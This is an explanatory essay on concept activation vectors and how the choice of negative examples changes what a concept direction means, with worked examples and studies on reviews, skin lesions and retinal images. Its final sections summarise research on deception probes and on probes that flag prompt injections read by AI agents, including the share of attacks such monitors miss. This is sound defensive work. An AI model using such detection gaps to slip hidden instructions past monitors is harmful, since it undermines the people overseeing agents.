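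### Measured effects in restaurant reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a harder test for explanation methods that uses text. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect (the food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. An edit might turn "excellent lobster" into "terrible lobster". The full collection has 15,089 texts. Five people checked each edit, and for 99% of the edits most of them agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

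The team then trained four language models to predict a review's star rating, from one to five. To measure an edit's effect on a model, they subtracted the model's five output probabilities for the original text from those for the edited version, which gave a list of five differences. In BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.9 stars on average, and changing the noise from bad to good raised it by 0.75.

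Each explanation method had to estimate these effects without access to the edited text. A TCAV score describes a whole class, so Abraham and colleagues instead used the concept sensitivities, one for each star rating. Differences in probability always lie between −1 and 1, so they passed the sensitivities through the tanh function, which maps any number into that range.

The table shows the cosine distance between the estimated and measured effects, which is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The "similar review" method finds another real review with the aspect ratings that the edited text should have, and compares the model's output for that review with its output for the original. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) repeatedly fits linear classifiers for a concept and removes the directions they use from the activation.

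| Model | Random guess | TCAV | Similar review | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

TCAV was no better than chance at estimating the direction of the effects in any of the four models. It did better on Euclidean distance, which also takes size into account. For BERT, its error was 0.82, compared with 0.94 for random guesses and 0.81 for the similar review. But its error in size alone was 0.78, larger than the 0.67 for random guesses. This pattern fits estimates that were much too small, since an estimate near zero is never very far from a modest effect.

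Abraham and colleagues do not determine why TCAV failed. A likely cause is the choice of concept examples and negatives. To fit the direction for "food", they contrasted reviews that mentioned the food, favourably or unfavourably, with reviews that did not. The direction therefore represents any mention of food, whether praise or complaint, although most people would expect good and bad food to have opposite effects on a rating.

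TCAV also received no information about which edit to predict. If it gives similar estimates for a review praising the food and for the same review with a complaint instead, an estimate that fits one edit is equally wrong for the reverse edit, and the two cosine distances average about 1. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes the benchmark's results as averages over all directions of change, so one would expect an error near 1 even if the sensitivities were accurate.

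The missing information does not fully explain TCAV's poor result, because INLP lacked it too and still did well on BERT and RoBERTa. INLP removes what a review says about the food, so its estimate can fall when the review praises the food and rise when it complains. A better test of TCAV would fit the direction from complaints to praise and score it on edits between the two. The published result shows that the sensitivities, as the team computed them, cannot predict the effect of an edit, but it leaves open whether sensitivities along a better-chosen direction could.

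### What later benchmarks found

The methods that later did best on these reviews take the intended change as an input. *MCCE* (2024) reports that the S-Learner, a regression from all four aspect ratings to the model's output, was one of the strongest methods in the original comparison, and that causal proxy models outperformed the existing approaches. A causal proxy model is a second model trained to predict the first model's output on the edited text, given the original text and a marker for the change.

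In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) criticise the restaurant benchmark for its short texts, its small set of simply related concepts, and its reliance on people's edits, which only approximate the true effect of a change. They wrote explicit rules for how concepts influence one another in three settings, for detecting disease, screening job applications, and predicting workplace violence. A language model turns the resulting concept values into text. To measure an effect, they change one concept, let the rules update the concepts that depend on it, keep all random elements fixed, and have the language model write the text again.

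Toker and colleagues also introduced order-faithfulness, a measure of whether an explanation ranks the effects of two changes correctly. It suits concept sensitivities better than a distance does, because their scale is arbitrary. Across five models, the best methods overall compared a text with a similar one in which the concept differs, as the similar-review method does. Toker and colleagues still found substantial room for improvement. The effects they measured are exact only within the artificial process that generated the texts, so a method could rank differently on real job applications.

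*ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that a concept's score absorbs the contributions of correlated concepts. If reviewers tend to praise food and service together, a high sensitivity for good food could come from good service. A better summary of the sensitivities would not solve this entanglement.

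## Why the negatives change what the direction means

Part of this entanglement comes from the negatives, because a concept direction reflects every average difference between the positive and negative examples. For the difference of means, a short derivation shows how much of the direction comes from the negatives and how changing them affects a TCAV score.

### A difference between two averages

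Suppose the analyst keeps the concept examples but replaces negatives that average *m*_N with others that average *m*_N′. The difference of means, *v* = *m*_C − *m*_N, then becomes

*v*′ = *m*_C − *m*_N′ = *v* + (*m*_N − *m*_N′)

Replacing one set of negatives with another shifts the direction by the difference between the two sets' averages. This shift doesn't depend on the concept examples, so if "striped", "red" and "woman" share the same negatives, switching them all to the same new set moves all three directions by the same vector (before scaling to length one).

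The effect on the TCAV score follows directly. If *g* is the gradient of the class logit at one input, the concept sensitivity is

*g* · *v* = *g* · *m*_C − *g* · *m*_N

The score is therefore the share of class inputs for which *g* · *m*_C is larger than *g* · *m*_N. It can be high because the concept examples lie where the class logit is higher than for a typical picture, or because the negatives lie where it is lower. The score does not distinguish between these two cases.

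In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) treat the concept examples and the negatives as random samples and show that the direction's average over repeated draws is the difference between the two population means. They warn that the direction can depend strongly on a "rather arbitrary" choice of negatives, which earlier work had largely overlooked. In one test, they contrasted the concept "blue" with random noise. A direction fitted this way points towards blue, but also towards anything that distinguishes a picture from noise. They also optimised a direction to push the sensitivities of three image classes towards the signs they chose. This is a worst case, because although negatives with the average *m*_C − *u* would in principle produce any direction *u*, there may be no set of real pictures with that average.

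Leaving out the negatives also changes what the direction means. *From Concepts to Components* (2025), which looks for the parts of transformers that handle a concept, sets the negative term to zero when a suitable negative set is hard to define. The direction is then *m*_C itself, which contrasts the concept with a point where every activation is zero. If some unit has an activation of 5 for every input, every concept's direction includes that 5.

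Language model research uses the term "concept vector" for several kinds of contrast. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) builds some vectors by subtracting the average activation for a set of baseline words from the activation for a single word. It builds others from 20 sentences about a concept and 20 about a contrasting one, such as deterministic and probabilistic algorithms. Both sets in that example are about algorithms, so the shared subject largely cancels. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) mostly uses negatives that are close in meaning but lack the concept. For some concepts it instead uses passages from the opposite pole, which it notes still express the concept.

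### Women, men and pictures without people

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 codes gender, with an activation of 1 for a woman, −1 for a man and 0 if there is no person. Unit 2 codes whether a person is present. Photographs of women then average (1, 1), photographs of men average (−1, 1), and random pictures without people average (0, 0). The difference of means gives three directions:

- "woman" against pictures without people: (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1)
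- "woman" against men: (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0)
- "man" against pictures without people: (−1, 1) − (0, 0) = (−1, 1)

The example class, "apron", has ten photographs. The second component of the gradient is 0.5 at all ten, so the apron logit always rises when a person is present. The first component varies. The table gives the concept sensitivities, computed with unscaled directions to keep the numbers simple.

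| First gradient component | "Woman" against pictures without people | "Woman" against men | "Man" against pictures without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.6 | 1.3 |
| −0.6 | −0.1 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
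| **TCAV score** | **0.8** | **0.4** | **1.0** |

Compared with pictures without people, "woman" raises the apron logit for eight photographs in ten, and "man" raises it for all ten. In a direct comparison, a step from men towards women lowers the logit for six. An analyst who ran only the first test would miss this decrease. Both tests for "woman" use the same model and the same photographs of women, but the negatives are pictures without people in the first and pictures of men in the second.

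The two directions for "woman" are related. If *m*_P is the point halfway between the averages for women and men, then in any layer

*m*_woman − *m*_N = (*m*_P − *m*_N) + ½(*m*_woman − *m*_man)

The first term points from the negatives to people in general, and the second points from people in general to women. In the example, the "person" term adds 0.5 to every sensitivity. This changes the sensitivities of four photographs from negative to positive, which raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8. New samples of pictures without people would still give a score near 0.8.

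### Subtracting directions that share their negatives

If two concepts *A* and *B* have the same negatives, subtracting their directions removes the negatives:

(*m*_A − *m*_N) − (*m*_B − *m*_N) = *m*_A − *m*_B

In the example, (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0), the direction for women against men. An analyst who has only the two directions against pictures without people can therefore compute the direct comparison without fitting a new probe. The sensitivities subtract in the same way, as each row of the table shows, but the TCAV scores do not, since 0.8 − 1.0 is not a meaningful score. The score for women against men is instead the share of photographs whose sensitivity to "woman" exceeds their sensitivity to "man", which is 0.4.

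Shared negatives also affect how similar two directions look. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often have directions far from right angles. If both concepts lie far from the negatives on the same side, both directions point mostly toward that side. Suppose unit 2 responded three times as strongly to people, so that women averaged (1, 3) and men (−1, 3). Against pictures without people, the directions for "woman" and "man" would have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although the two concepts have opposite values in unit 1. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that this mechanism caused the similar directions for opposite signs of melanoma.

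Kim and colleagues proposed fitting one concept directly against another when the difference between them is of interest. For textures, they fitted each of stripes, dots and mesh against the other two combined. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) builds its vectors only by fitting one concept against another, so it describes them as representing a relationship between concepts.

Such scores are relative, which limits how high they can be together. If the directions are differences of means and the three sets are of equal size, each texture's average has weight 1 in its own direction and −½ in each of the other two, so the three directions add up to zero. The three sensitivities of any photograph therefore add up to zero, and at most two of them can be positive. The average of the three TCAV scores cannot exceed 2/3, even if the network relies heavily on all three textures.

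Subtracting the two directions cancels "person" only if they are unscaled. Suppose unit 1 responded twice as strongly to men as to women, so that men averaged (−2, 1). The correct difference would be (3, 0). Scaling both directions to length one before subtracting gives about (1.60, 0.26), which still contains some of "person". A photograph with the gradient (−0.05, 0.5) would have a negative sensitivity to the correct difference but a positive sensitivity to the scaled one.

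FastCAV causes a similar error when the concept sets differ in size, because it multiplies each difference of means by the negatives' share of the inputs. With 60 negatives, 60 women and 30 men, the factor is 1/2 for women and 2/3 for men. In the original example, the subtraction then gives (1.17, −0.17) instead of a multiple of (2, 0). If the two concepts have different negatives, the difference between those negatives' averages also remains.

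### Concept examples among the negatives

A random pool can contain the concept itself. This sounds like a serious flaw, but in one important case it hardly matters. Suppose the pool consists only of women and men, and a share *p* of them are women. Its average is *p* *m*_woman + (1 − *p*) *m*_man, so the direction for "woman" is

*m*_woman − *p* *m*_woman − (1 − *p*) *m*_man = (1 − *p*)(*m*_woman − *m*_man)

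This is the direction for women against men, multiplied by 1 − *p*. Even if 90% of the pool are women, the example gives (0.2, 0), which points the same way as (2, 0) and has the same TCAV score, 0.4. Since a shorter difference is harder to tell from chance, the analyst may need more negatives. The direction for "man" is *p*(*m*_man − *m*_woman), which points the opposite way, so the scores for "woman" and "man" add to 1 unless some sensitivities are zero.

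For their income predictor, Wenkmann and Garreau took the concepts "female" and "male" from the sex column of the data and drew random negatives from the training set, where every row describes a person. The "female" direction therefore reflects how women differ from men, whereas with random negatives from a general photo collection it may reflect how women differ from landscapes.

Most photo collections include photos with and without people. If a share *q* of the pool shows nobody and the rest is half women and half men, the pool in the example averages (0, 1 − *q*), so the direction for "woman" is (1, *q*) and the direction for "man" is (−1, *q*).

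| Share of the pool without people | Score for "woman" | Score for "man" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Depending on the negative pool, an analyst could conclude that "woman" lowers the apron logit, has no consistent effect on it or raises it. The scores for "woman" and "man" both rise as people become rarer in the pool, so high scores for both suggest that the pool lacks something the two concepts share. Scores that add up to 1 are weaker evidence that the pool is suitable, since other differences may happen to cancel out.

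The contamination rule also assumes that the concept examples are typical of the women in the pool. If their average *m*_C differs from *m*_woman, the direction becomes

(*m*_C − *m*_woman) + (1 − *p*)(*m*_woman − *m*_man)

A larger share of women shrinks only the second term. Suppose the analyst collected close-up portraits, which average (1, 1.5) because the person fills the frame. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the direction from (1, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.5) and raises the score from 0.6 to 1.0, because the direction now mostly reflects the difference between portraits and ordinary photographs.

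### Logistic regression with ever more negatives

Concept examples are usually scarce and random negatives plentiful, so it is natural to ask what a logistic regression does as the negatives increase and the concept examples stay the same. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, answered this for rare events such as fraud, and Wenkmann and Garreau applied his analysis to concept directions. The constant *b* falls without limit, because the concept becomes ever rarer in the data, but under mild conditions the vector *w* settles on a solution of

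*m*_C = E[*z* e^(*w*·*z*)] / E[e^(*w*·*z*)]

Here *z* is the activation of a negative, and E is the average over the population of negatives. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the negatives' activations, with more weight on those further along *w*. In effect, the regression searches for the *w* that makes this weighted average equal the concept's average.

The concept examples affect this equation only through their average. Owen tested how well this holds in a finite dataset of 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a target. He replaced all 608 with a single point at their average and refitted the regression. The two regressions' scores for the compounds had a correlation above 0.999. The data had only six variables, far fewer than a typical network layer has.

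Variety among the concept examples therefore eventually stops affecting the concept direction. If half the "striped" pictures show barcodes and half show tigers, the regression treats them all as if they lay midway between the two groups, at a point that may resemble neither. When the rare cases form clearly separate clusters, Owen suggests fitting a separate regression to each one.

The negatives have more influence, because their whole distribution stays in the equation. If they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the solution is

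*w* = Σ_N⁻¹(*m*_C − *m*_N)

where Σ_N is the covariance matrix of the negatives, which records how much each unit varies among them and how the units vary together. A standard derivation of a similar formula assumes that both sets are Gaussian with the same covariance. Owen's result needs neither assumption about the concept examples. In his numerical test with a single unit, the formula predicts a coefficient of 1. The fitted value was 1.57 with 10 negatives, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 1,000.

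Two pools of negatives with the same average can therefore give different directions. In the example of "woman" against pictures without people, the averages are still (1, 1) and (0, 0), but both units now vary independently around the negatives' average. If the variances are 1 in unit 1 and 0.25 in unit 2, logistic regression gives the direction (1, 4), and all ten photographs have positive sensitivities. If the variances are swapped, the direction is (4, 1) and the score falls to 0.5. The difference of means gives a score of 0.8 in both cases. Logistic regression emphasises the units in which the negatives vary least, because a given difference stands out more in those units.

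In practice, analysts add a penalty. Wenkmann and Garreau derive the corresponding equation for the penalised fit, and with Gaussian negatives it gives

*w* = (Σ_N + *k*I)⁻¹(*m*_C − *m*_N)

where I is the identity matrix and *k* is the weight of the penalty divided by the number of concept examples. A larger *k* makes the negatives' spread matter less. With *k* = 1, the direction (4, 1) becomes (0.8, 0.5) and its score rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Like logistic regression, ridge regression with a heavy penalty approaches the difference of means, as Schnoor and colleagues showed for sets of equal size.

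Both rules from the difference of means hold only partly. With Gaussian negatives and no penalty, subtracting two directions that share their negatives gives Σ_N⁻¹(*m*_A − *m*_B). The negatives' mean cancels, but their covariance, Σ_N, still affects the result. If both units have a variance of 1 among the pictures without people and a correlation of 0.5, subtracting "man" from "woman" gives a multiple of (2, −1) instead of (2, 0), and the TCAV score falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

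For a pool of women and men, Owen's formula for mixtures of Gaussian groups shows that the direction keeps its orientation as the share of women, *p*, changes if both groups have the same covariance and the concept examples have the same average as the women in the pool. If the covariances differ, the direction can turn. Even when the orientation stays the same, the length does not shrink by a factor of 1 − *p*, as it does for the difference of means. For example, if a single unit averages 1 for women and −1 for men, with a variance of 1 in each group, a pool that is half women shrinks the coefficient to 26% of its value against men alone, compared with 50% for the difference of means.

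Without a penalty, the limit exists only if some negatives lie beyond the concept's average in every direction and extreme values are not too common among them. When Owen used negatives between 0 and 1 and concept examples that averaged 1.25, the coefficient kept growing as he added negatives. When he used negatives from a distribution with very heavy tails, the coefficient shrank towards zero.

Wenkmann and Garreau argue that the negatives generally surround the concept's average in practice. Their argument applies to the whole population of negatives, but they used only 10 to 300 per fit. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, 300 negatives almost never surround any point. The formula is therefore a guide to what the negatives contribute, but it does not reliably predict a particular fit.

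For the SVM, Wenkmann and Garreau average the loss over all inputs, so a fixed number of concept examples loses weight as negatives are added. As the number of negatives grows without bound, the concept examples drop out of the objective, which is then smallest when *w* is zero. An analyst with far more negatives than concept examples should give the two sets equal total weight before fitting an SVM.

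### When random negatives are harmless

Wenkmann and Garreau use random negatives throughout because they are easier to obtain than examples of a contrary concept. Whether this choice affects the results depends on the class output as well as on the pictures. With the difference of means, replacing random negatives with matched ones adds *g* · (*m*_N − *m*_N′) to an input's concept sensitivity. The sensitivity changes sign only if this term has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude than the original sensitivity. An analyst needs only the average activation of the matched set to check this for every input in the class.

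Random negatives are therefore harmless if they differ from matched ones only in ways that barely affect the class output. They are also harmless for a comparison of women and men if the pool consists of women and men who resemble the concept examples in other respects. They change what the direction means when the concept presupposes something that much of the pool lacks. For example, "woman" presupposes a person, "irregular blood vessel" a skin lesion, and "praise for the food" a mention of food. Even "striped" can have this problem, because close-ups of striped fabric, unlike random photographs, show no whole objects.

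*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) shows the same ambiguity in models that learn a visual concept from a few example pictures. A picture of a camel with a certain texture and pattern could be an example of its shape, its texture or its pattern, and a negative that differs only in shape shows that the concept is the shape. None of the models scored above 0.58 out of 1 with only the positive example or only the negatives, and they improved only when they had both. The study did not fit concept directions, but an analyst's concept examples are ambiguous in the same way.

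A direct comparison between two groups includes every average difference between them. Suppose a third unit codes kitchens, which appear in 60% of the photographs of women but only 20% of those of men. The direction for women against men is then (2, 0, 0.4). If the apron logit has the gradient (0, 0.5, 1), it responds to people and kitchens but not to gender. Its sensitivity to "woman" is still 0.4 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1. Subtracting two directions that share their negatives would give the same result, because the difference in kitchens would remain. To remove that difference, the analyst would need photographs of men that show kitchens as often as the photographs of women do.

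## Choosing a negative set

The negatives determine what the analyst compares the concept with. The table shows six common negative sets for the concept "woman" and the class "apron".

| Negatives | Example | Meaning of a positive sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs from the training data | Any training photographs | The apron logit rises from a typical training picture towards women |
| Random inputs from another dataset | Any photographs from a stock-photo site | It rises from that site's typical picture towards women |
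| Inputs labelled as lacking the concept | Photographs labelled "no woman" | It rises from pictures without women towards women |
| Examples of a rival concept | Photographs of men | It rises from men towards women |
| Matched or edited pairs | The same scenes with men in the women's place | It rises from men towards women while the scene stays the same |
| Hard negatives | Kitchens without a woman in them | It rises towards women, and not only towards their usual surroundings |

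### Random inputs

Random inputs from the training data are useful negatives for a first look at many concepts. They need no labels, they are typical of the data the network learned from, and the same pool can be used for every concept. They work best for concepts that could appear in almost any input, such as a colour in a photograph, and worst for concepts that can only appear with something most of the pool lacks.

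Randomly drawn negatives also make the accuracy check harder to interpret, because some of them show the concept. If a share *p* of the negatives show it, even a perfect detector classifies those as positives, so its measured accuracy on equally large positive and negative sets is 1 − *p*/2. For a concept that appears in 40% of the pool, this is 80%. An analyst can avoid the problem by removing from the test negatives any pictures that show the concept.

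An outside auditor may have no access to the training data and has to draw random inputs from another dataset. This is harmless if the concept examples come from the same dataset. If they come from a different source, the direction also picks up the difference between the two sources. With *m*_S as the average activation of random pictures from the concept examples' source, the difference of means splits into two parts:

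*m*_C − *m*_N = (*m*_C − *m*_S) + (*m*_S − *m*_N)

If the concept examples and the negatives come from different sources, the fitted direction can also reflect differences between the sources, such as cropping, resolution and lighting. These differences are the same for every concept from that source. This problem can arise when the concept examples come from an image search engine and the negatives are random training pictures. To measure it, the analyst can fit a direction between random pictures from the two sources and compute its TCAV score. If that score is far from 0.5, the negatives should come from the same source as the concept examples.

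Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, changed the whole probe dataset, the labelled collection that supplies both the concept examples and the negatives. They probed a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures). For each of 32 concepts, they fitted one direction per dataset. They measured how well each direction detected its concept by the AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random picture without it. The average AUC was 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal.

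Both directions detected the concept well, but they were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (an angle of about 85 degrees). Among five concepts that the team picked at random, the similarity ranged from −0.02 for "rock" to 0.27 for "ceiling". When Schmalwasser and colleagues applied two fitting methods to the same pictures, the directions were closer, at 39 and 48 degrees apart.

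This experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the negatives, because the concept examples changed with them. Combining ADE20k's rocks with Pascal's negatives would not help, since the direction would also include the difference between the datasets. Some of the change was also due to chance, because dogs appear in only 0.5% of ADE20k's pictures, compared with 12.0% of Pascal's, which leaves about 60 pictures of dogs for fitting the ADE20k direction. A low similarity between directions does not prove that their TCAV scores differ, because two very different directions can both raise the same logit.

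Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This keeps the test close to the inputs the network was built for, but researchers still have to choose which negatives to take from the dataset. It may contain, for example, many pictures of men and many without people.

Pure noise is the most extreme choice of random input. *Adversarial TCAV* (Soni, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes its random examples as random tensors, which are arrays of random numbers, rather than photographs. The team measured recall, the share of a concept's pictures that the classifier puts on the concept's side of the boundary. A "fins" classifier in VGG16 recognised only 18.35% of pictures of tiger sharks and great white sharks. The team then changed the fitting method to widen the margin between the concept examples and the random ones, which raised recall to 76.83%.

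Recall also depended heavily on the random seed, which determines the random examples. Over 50 seeds, a "tail" classifier's recall on cat pictures ranged from 18% to 86%, with a standard deviation of 20.85 percentage points. Soni and colleagues reduced the standard deviation to 6.4 points by making the random examples perpendicular to the concept and averaging the resulting classifiers.

These results are a reason for caution about single fits, but they are weaker evidence about TCAV scores, because recall depends on the boundary's position as well as its orientation, and a TCAV score uses only the orientation. High recall also does not prove that a direction is good, since a classifier that put every picture on the concept's side would have a recall of 100%. A direction fitted against noise may mostly separate photographs from noise, so the figures may not apply when the negatives are random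 photographs.

### Inputs labelled as lacking the concept

If the inputs are labelled, the analyst can exclude those that contain the concept from the negatives. This usually makes the two sets easier to separate. But inputs can lack a concept for different reasons. A skin lesion without irregular blood vessels may have regular vessels or no visible vessels at all, and the two kinds of negatives give different concept directions.

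Nicolson and colleagues faced this problem in their melanoma study, which they modelled on earlier work by Yan and colleagues. Yan and colleagues had used concept directions in skin cancer diagnosis but had not made clear which negatives they chose. The network was a ResNet-50 trained first on everyday photographs and then on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion images, and its AUC for melanoma was 0.91.

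The concept examples came from derm7pt, another collection of skin images, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts. The experts marked each sign as regular or typical, irregular or atypical, or absent. Nicolson and colleagues added labels for dark corners, dark borders and rulers as possible confounders, which are features unrelated to the disease that a network might still use. For each concept, they used 70 images and fitted 30 directions, each with a different random draw of negatives.

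The clinical directions were 50–65% accurate with random negatives and 60–75% accurate with images labelled "absent". Directions for the confounders were 80–90% accurate, which the team attributes to the confounders' simplicity. Random skin images can show the sign being probed, so some of the improvement with "absent" images may only reflect cleaner test sets.

The TCAV scores were similar with either set of negatives, and many were consistent across layers. The scores for irregular and atypical signs were high for melanoma, as medical knowledge would predict. An analyst who saw only these scores could have concluded that the network judges lesions roughly as a dermatologist does.

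The similarities between the directions undermined that conclusion. With the "absent" negatives, opposite signs often had the most similar directions. For example, the direction for regular vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the direction for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. The likely reason is that regular and irregular vessels share the same "absent" images, so both directions include the difference between having no vessels and having vessels. With random negatives, all the concepts share the same pool, so no pair stands out.

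A similarity of 0.11 is small, and it does not show that the directions represent only the presence of vessels. But a direction labelled "irregular vessels" should not be closer to "regular vessels" than to unrelated signs. The team therefore trusted neither set of clinical directions, because the first had poor accuracy and the directions in the second did not match their labels. An analyst could test for irregularity itself by using the images with regular vessels as negatives.

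The confounders' directions were more accurate, but their TCAV scores were still hard to interpret. The direction for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the picture, so the team refitted the confounders' directions with randomly flipped images. This improved accuracy and made more TCAV scores significant. But the score for rulers was above the chance level in one layer and below it in a later one, even though the two directions' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point.

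### Examples of a rival concept

Kim and colleagues use the term "relative concept activation vector" for a direction fitted with examples of a related concept as the negatives. It is useful for testing which of several related concepts matters most for a class, because these concepts can all get the same score when the negatives are random.

Suppose that, for every photograph of a fire engine, a step in the direction from a typical picture to a colour raises the fire engine logit at a rate of 3 for red, 2.5 for yellow, 1 for blue and 0.5 for green. With random negatives, all four colours get a TCAV score of 1, so the scores do not rank them. If red and yellow are compared directly, with differences of means as concept vectors, the sensitivity to red against yellow is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so red gets a score of 1 and yellow gets 0.

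The score depends on which rivals the analyst includes. Against blue and green together, the sensitivity to yellow is 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75, so yellow's score is 1 again. A high relative score may only mean that the rivals are weak. A concept with a low relative score can still be important, since even green raises the logit here compared with a typical picture.

The choice of negative set affects what some of the best-known TCAV results mean. Kim and colleagues label their main results for GoogLeNet and Inception V3, including those for zebras and fire engines, as relative TCAV, which uses images of related concepts as the negative examples. The zebra scores therefore show that "striped" mattered more than the other textures did, which is a narrower claim than saying stripes matter compared with ordinary pictures.

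They also used relative directions on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) in photographs of the retina. At level 4, the signs doctors use for that level got high scores and an unrelated sign got a low one. At level 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe level also got a fairly high score. This was consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded level 1 images as level 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1. The scores come from comparing diagnostic signs with one another, so they do not show how the logit would change between a healthy retina and one with aneurysms.

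A rival concept makes a poor negative set if the concept being probed has no natural opposite, or if the rival's examples differ from the concept's in other ways. For example, photographs of men used as negatives for "woman" also show different clothes and places.

### Matched and edited pairs

Matching removes such differences by pairing each concept example with a negative that resembles it in other respects. The analyst can look for similar inputs or edit the concept examples, as Abraham and colleagues did when they had people change one aspect of a restaurant review. Pairs suit questions about one specific change, such as replacing a woman with a man in the same kitchen.

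Pairs also make the estimate more precise. In the earlier two-unit example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 shifted the difference of means by about 0.9 in each unit when both sets had 60 pictures. If every negative is an exact copy of a concept example without the stripes, both sets contain the same noise, so the difference of means is exactly (1, 0). A classifier can still give the misleading direction (1, −1) on these pairs, so the choice of estimator still matters.

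Editing can introduce other differences between the two sets. If the analyst removes stripes with image software, the direction may capture the blur the software leaves. The analyst could reduce this problem by editing the concept examples in a similar way but keeping their stripes, so that both sets have the blur.

The analyst can also match the negatives to the positives too closely. A network may recognise women partly by their hairstyles and clothes. If the men in the negatives have the same hairstyles and clothes, the direction leaves out these cues. It is then suitable for studying how the network responds to faces, but not how it responds to women as they usually appear in photographs.

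Researchers often use contrast pairs to fit steering directions for language models. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations to push its text towards a concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that the positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format or task framing, so the direction may represent these features instead of the intended concept.

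Even pairs that share the same question can give different directions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) computed the average difference between the activations for an answer that shows a behaviour and an answer to the same question that doesn't. Different prompt types gave vectors that differed in direction and in how well they steered the model, though all had a positive effect on average. A positive average effect is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the only or best direction for a behaviour. Steering worked better when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the vector.

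The instructions used to create a contrast can affect a probe's performance much more than the training dataset does. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examined deception probes fitted by contrasting a model's activations under an instruction to be honest with those under an instruction to be dishonest. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, while the choice of training dataset, such as scientific or historical facts, explained only 2.5%.

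A difference of means would behave similarly, because the facts are the same on both sides and mostly cancel, while the instructions differ. However, the percentages do not isolate the effect of the negatives, because changing the pair of instructions changes the positives as well as the negatives. They also depend on which instructions and datasets the study included.

### Hard negatives

Hard negatives share the concept's usual surroundings but lack the concept. For "striped", they might be close-ups of plain and dotted fabric. They are useful when the analyst suspects that a direction reflects the surroundings, and they need less precise matching than pairs do.

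Kale and Vishwanath (2026) compared kinds of negatives on a security task in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. An AI agent that reads emails or files for its user may come across a prompt injection, which is text where an attacker has hidden instructions. A linear probe on the agent's activations can flag such text for a slower check. The concept examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection.

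The usual negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs. These moments lack the injection, but they also come at different points in the conversation, and the agent has usually just read a shorter text. To show how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text lengths, without using the model's activations. In applications it had seen in training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.96–0.98 on the usual test, almost as good as the probes.

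They then added two kinds of negatives. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A look-alike is formatted like an attack but contains a harmless notice. They ran six open language models about 23,000 times each on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The table shows the median share of harmless cases that the probe flagged in familiar applications. Every row uses the same classifier and layer, and no probe's training data included harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

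| Negatives | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual negatives | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Adding clean moments from other positions helped much less than adding the same number of clean twins, so the improvement came more from the matching than from the extra data. Each kind of negative mainly removed the error it was designed for, and only using both kinds together removed both errors.

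The usual test gave all the probes an AUC near 1.00, so it would not have revealed any of this. The effect also appeared in a simple classifier that used only the text, not activations. It flagged 81% of look-alikes after training on the usual data and 4% after training on the extended data.

The better negatives did not improve every result. In new applications, the probe with all the additions flagged only 6% of clean twins, but it caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for a standard probe. Much of this drop came from the new probe's lower scores overall, since it ranked these attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did. When the team set a strict threshold using normal traffic from the new application, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the new one caught 74%.

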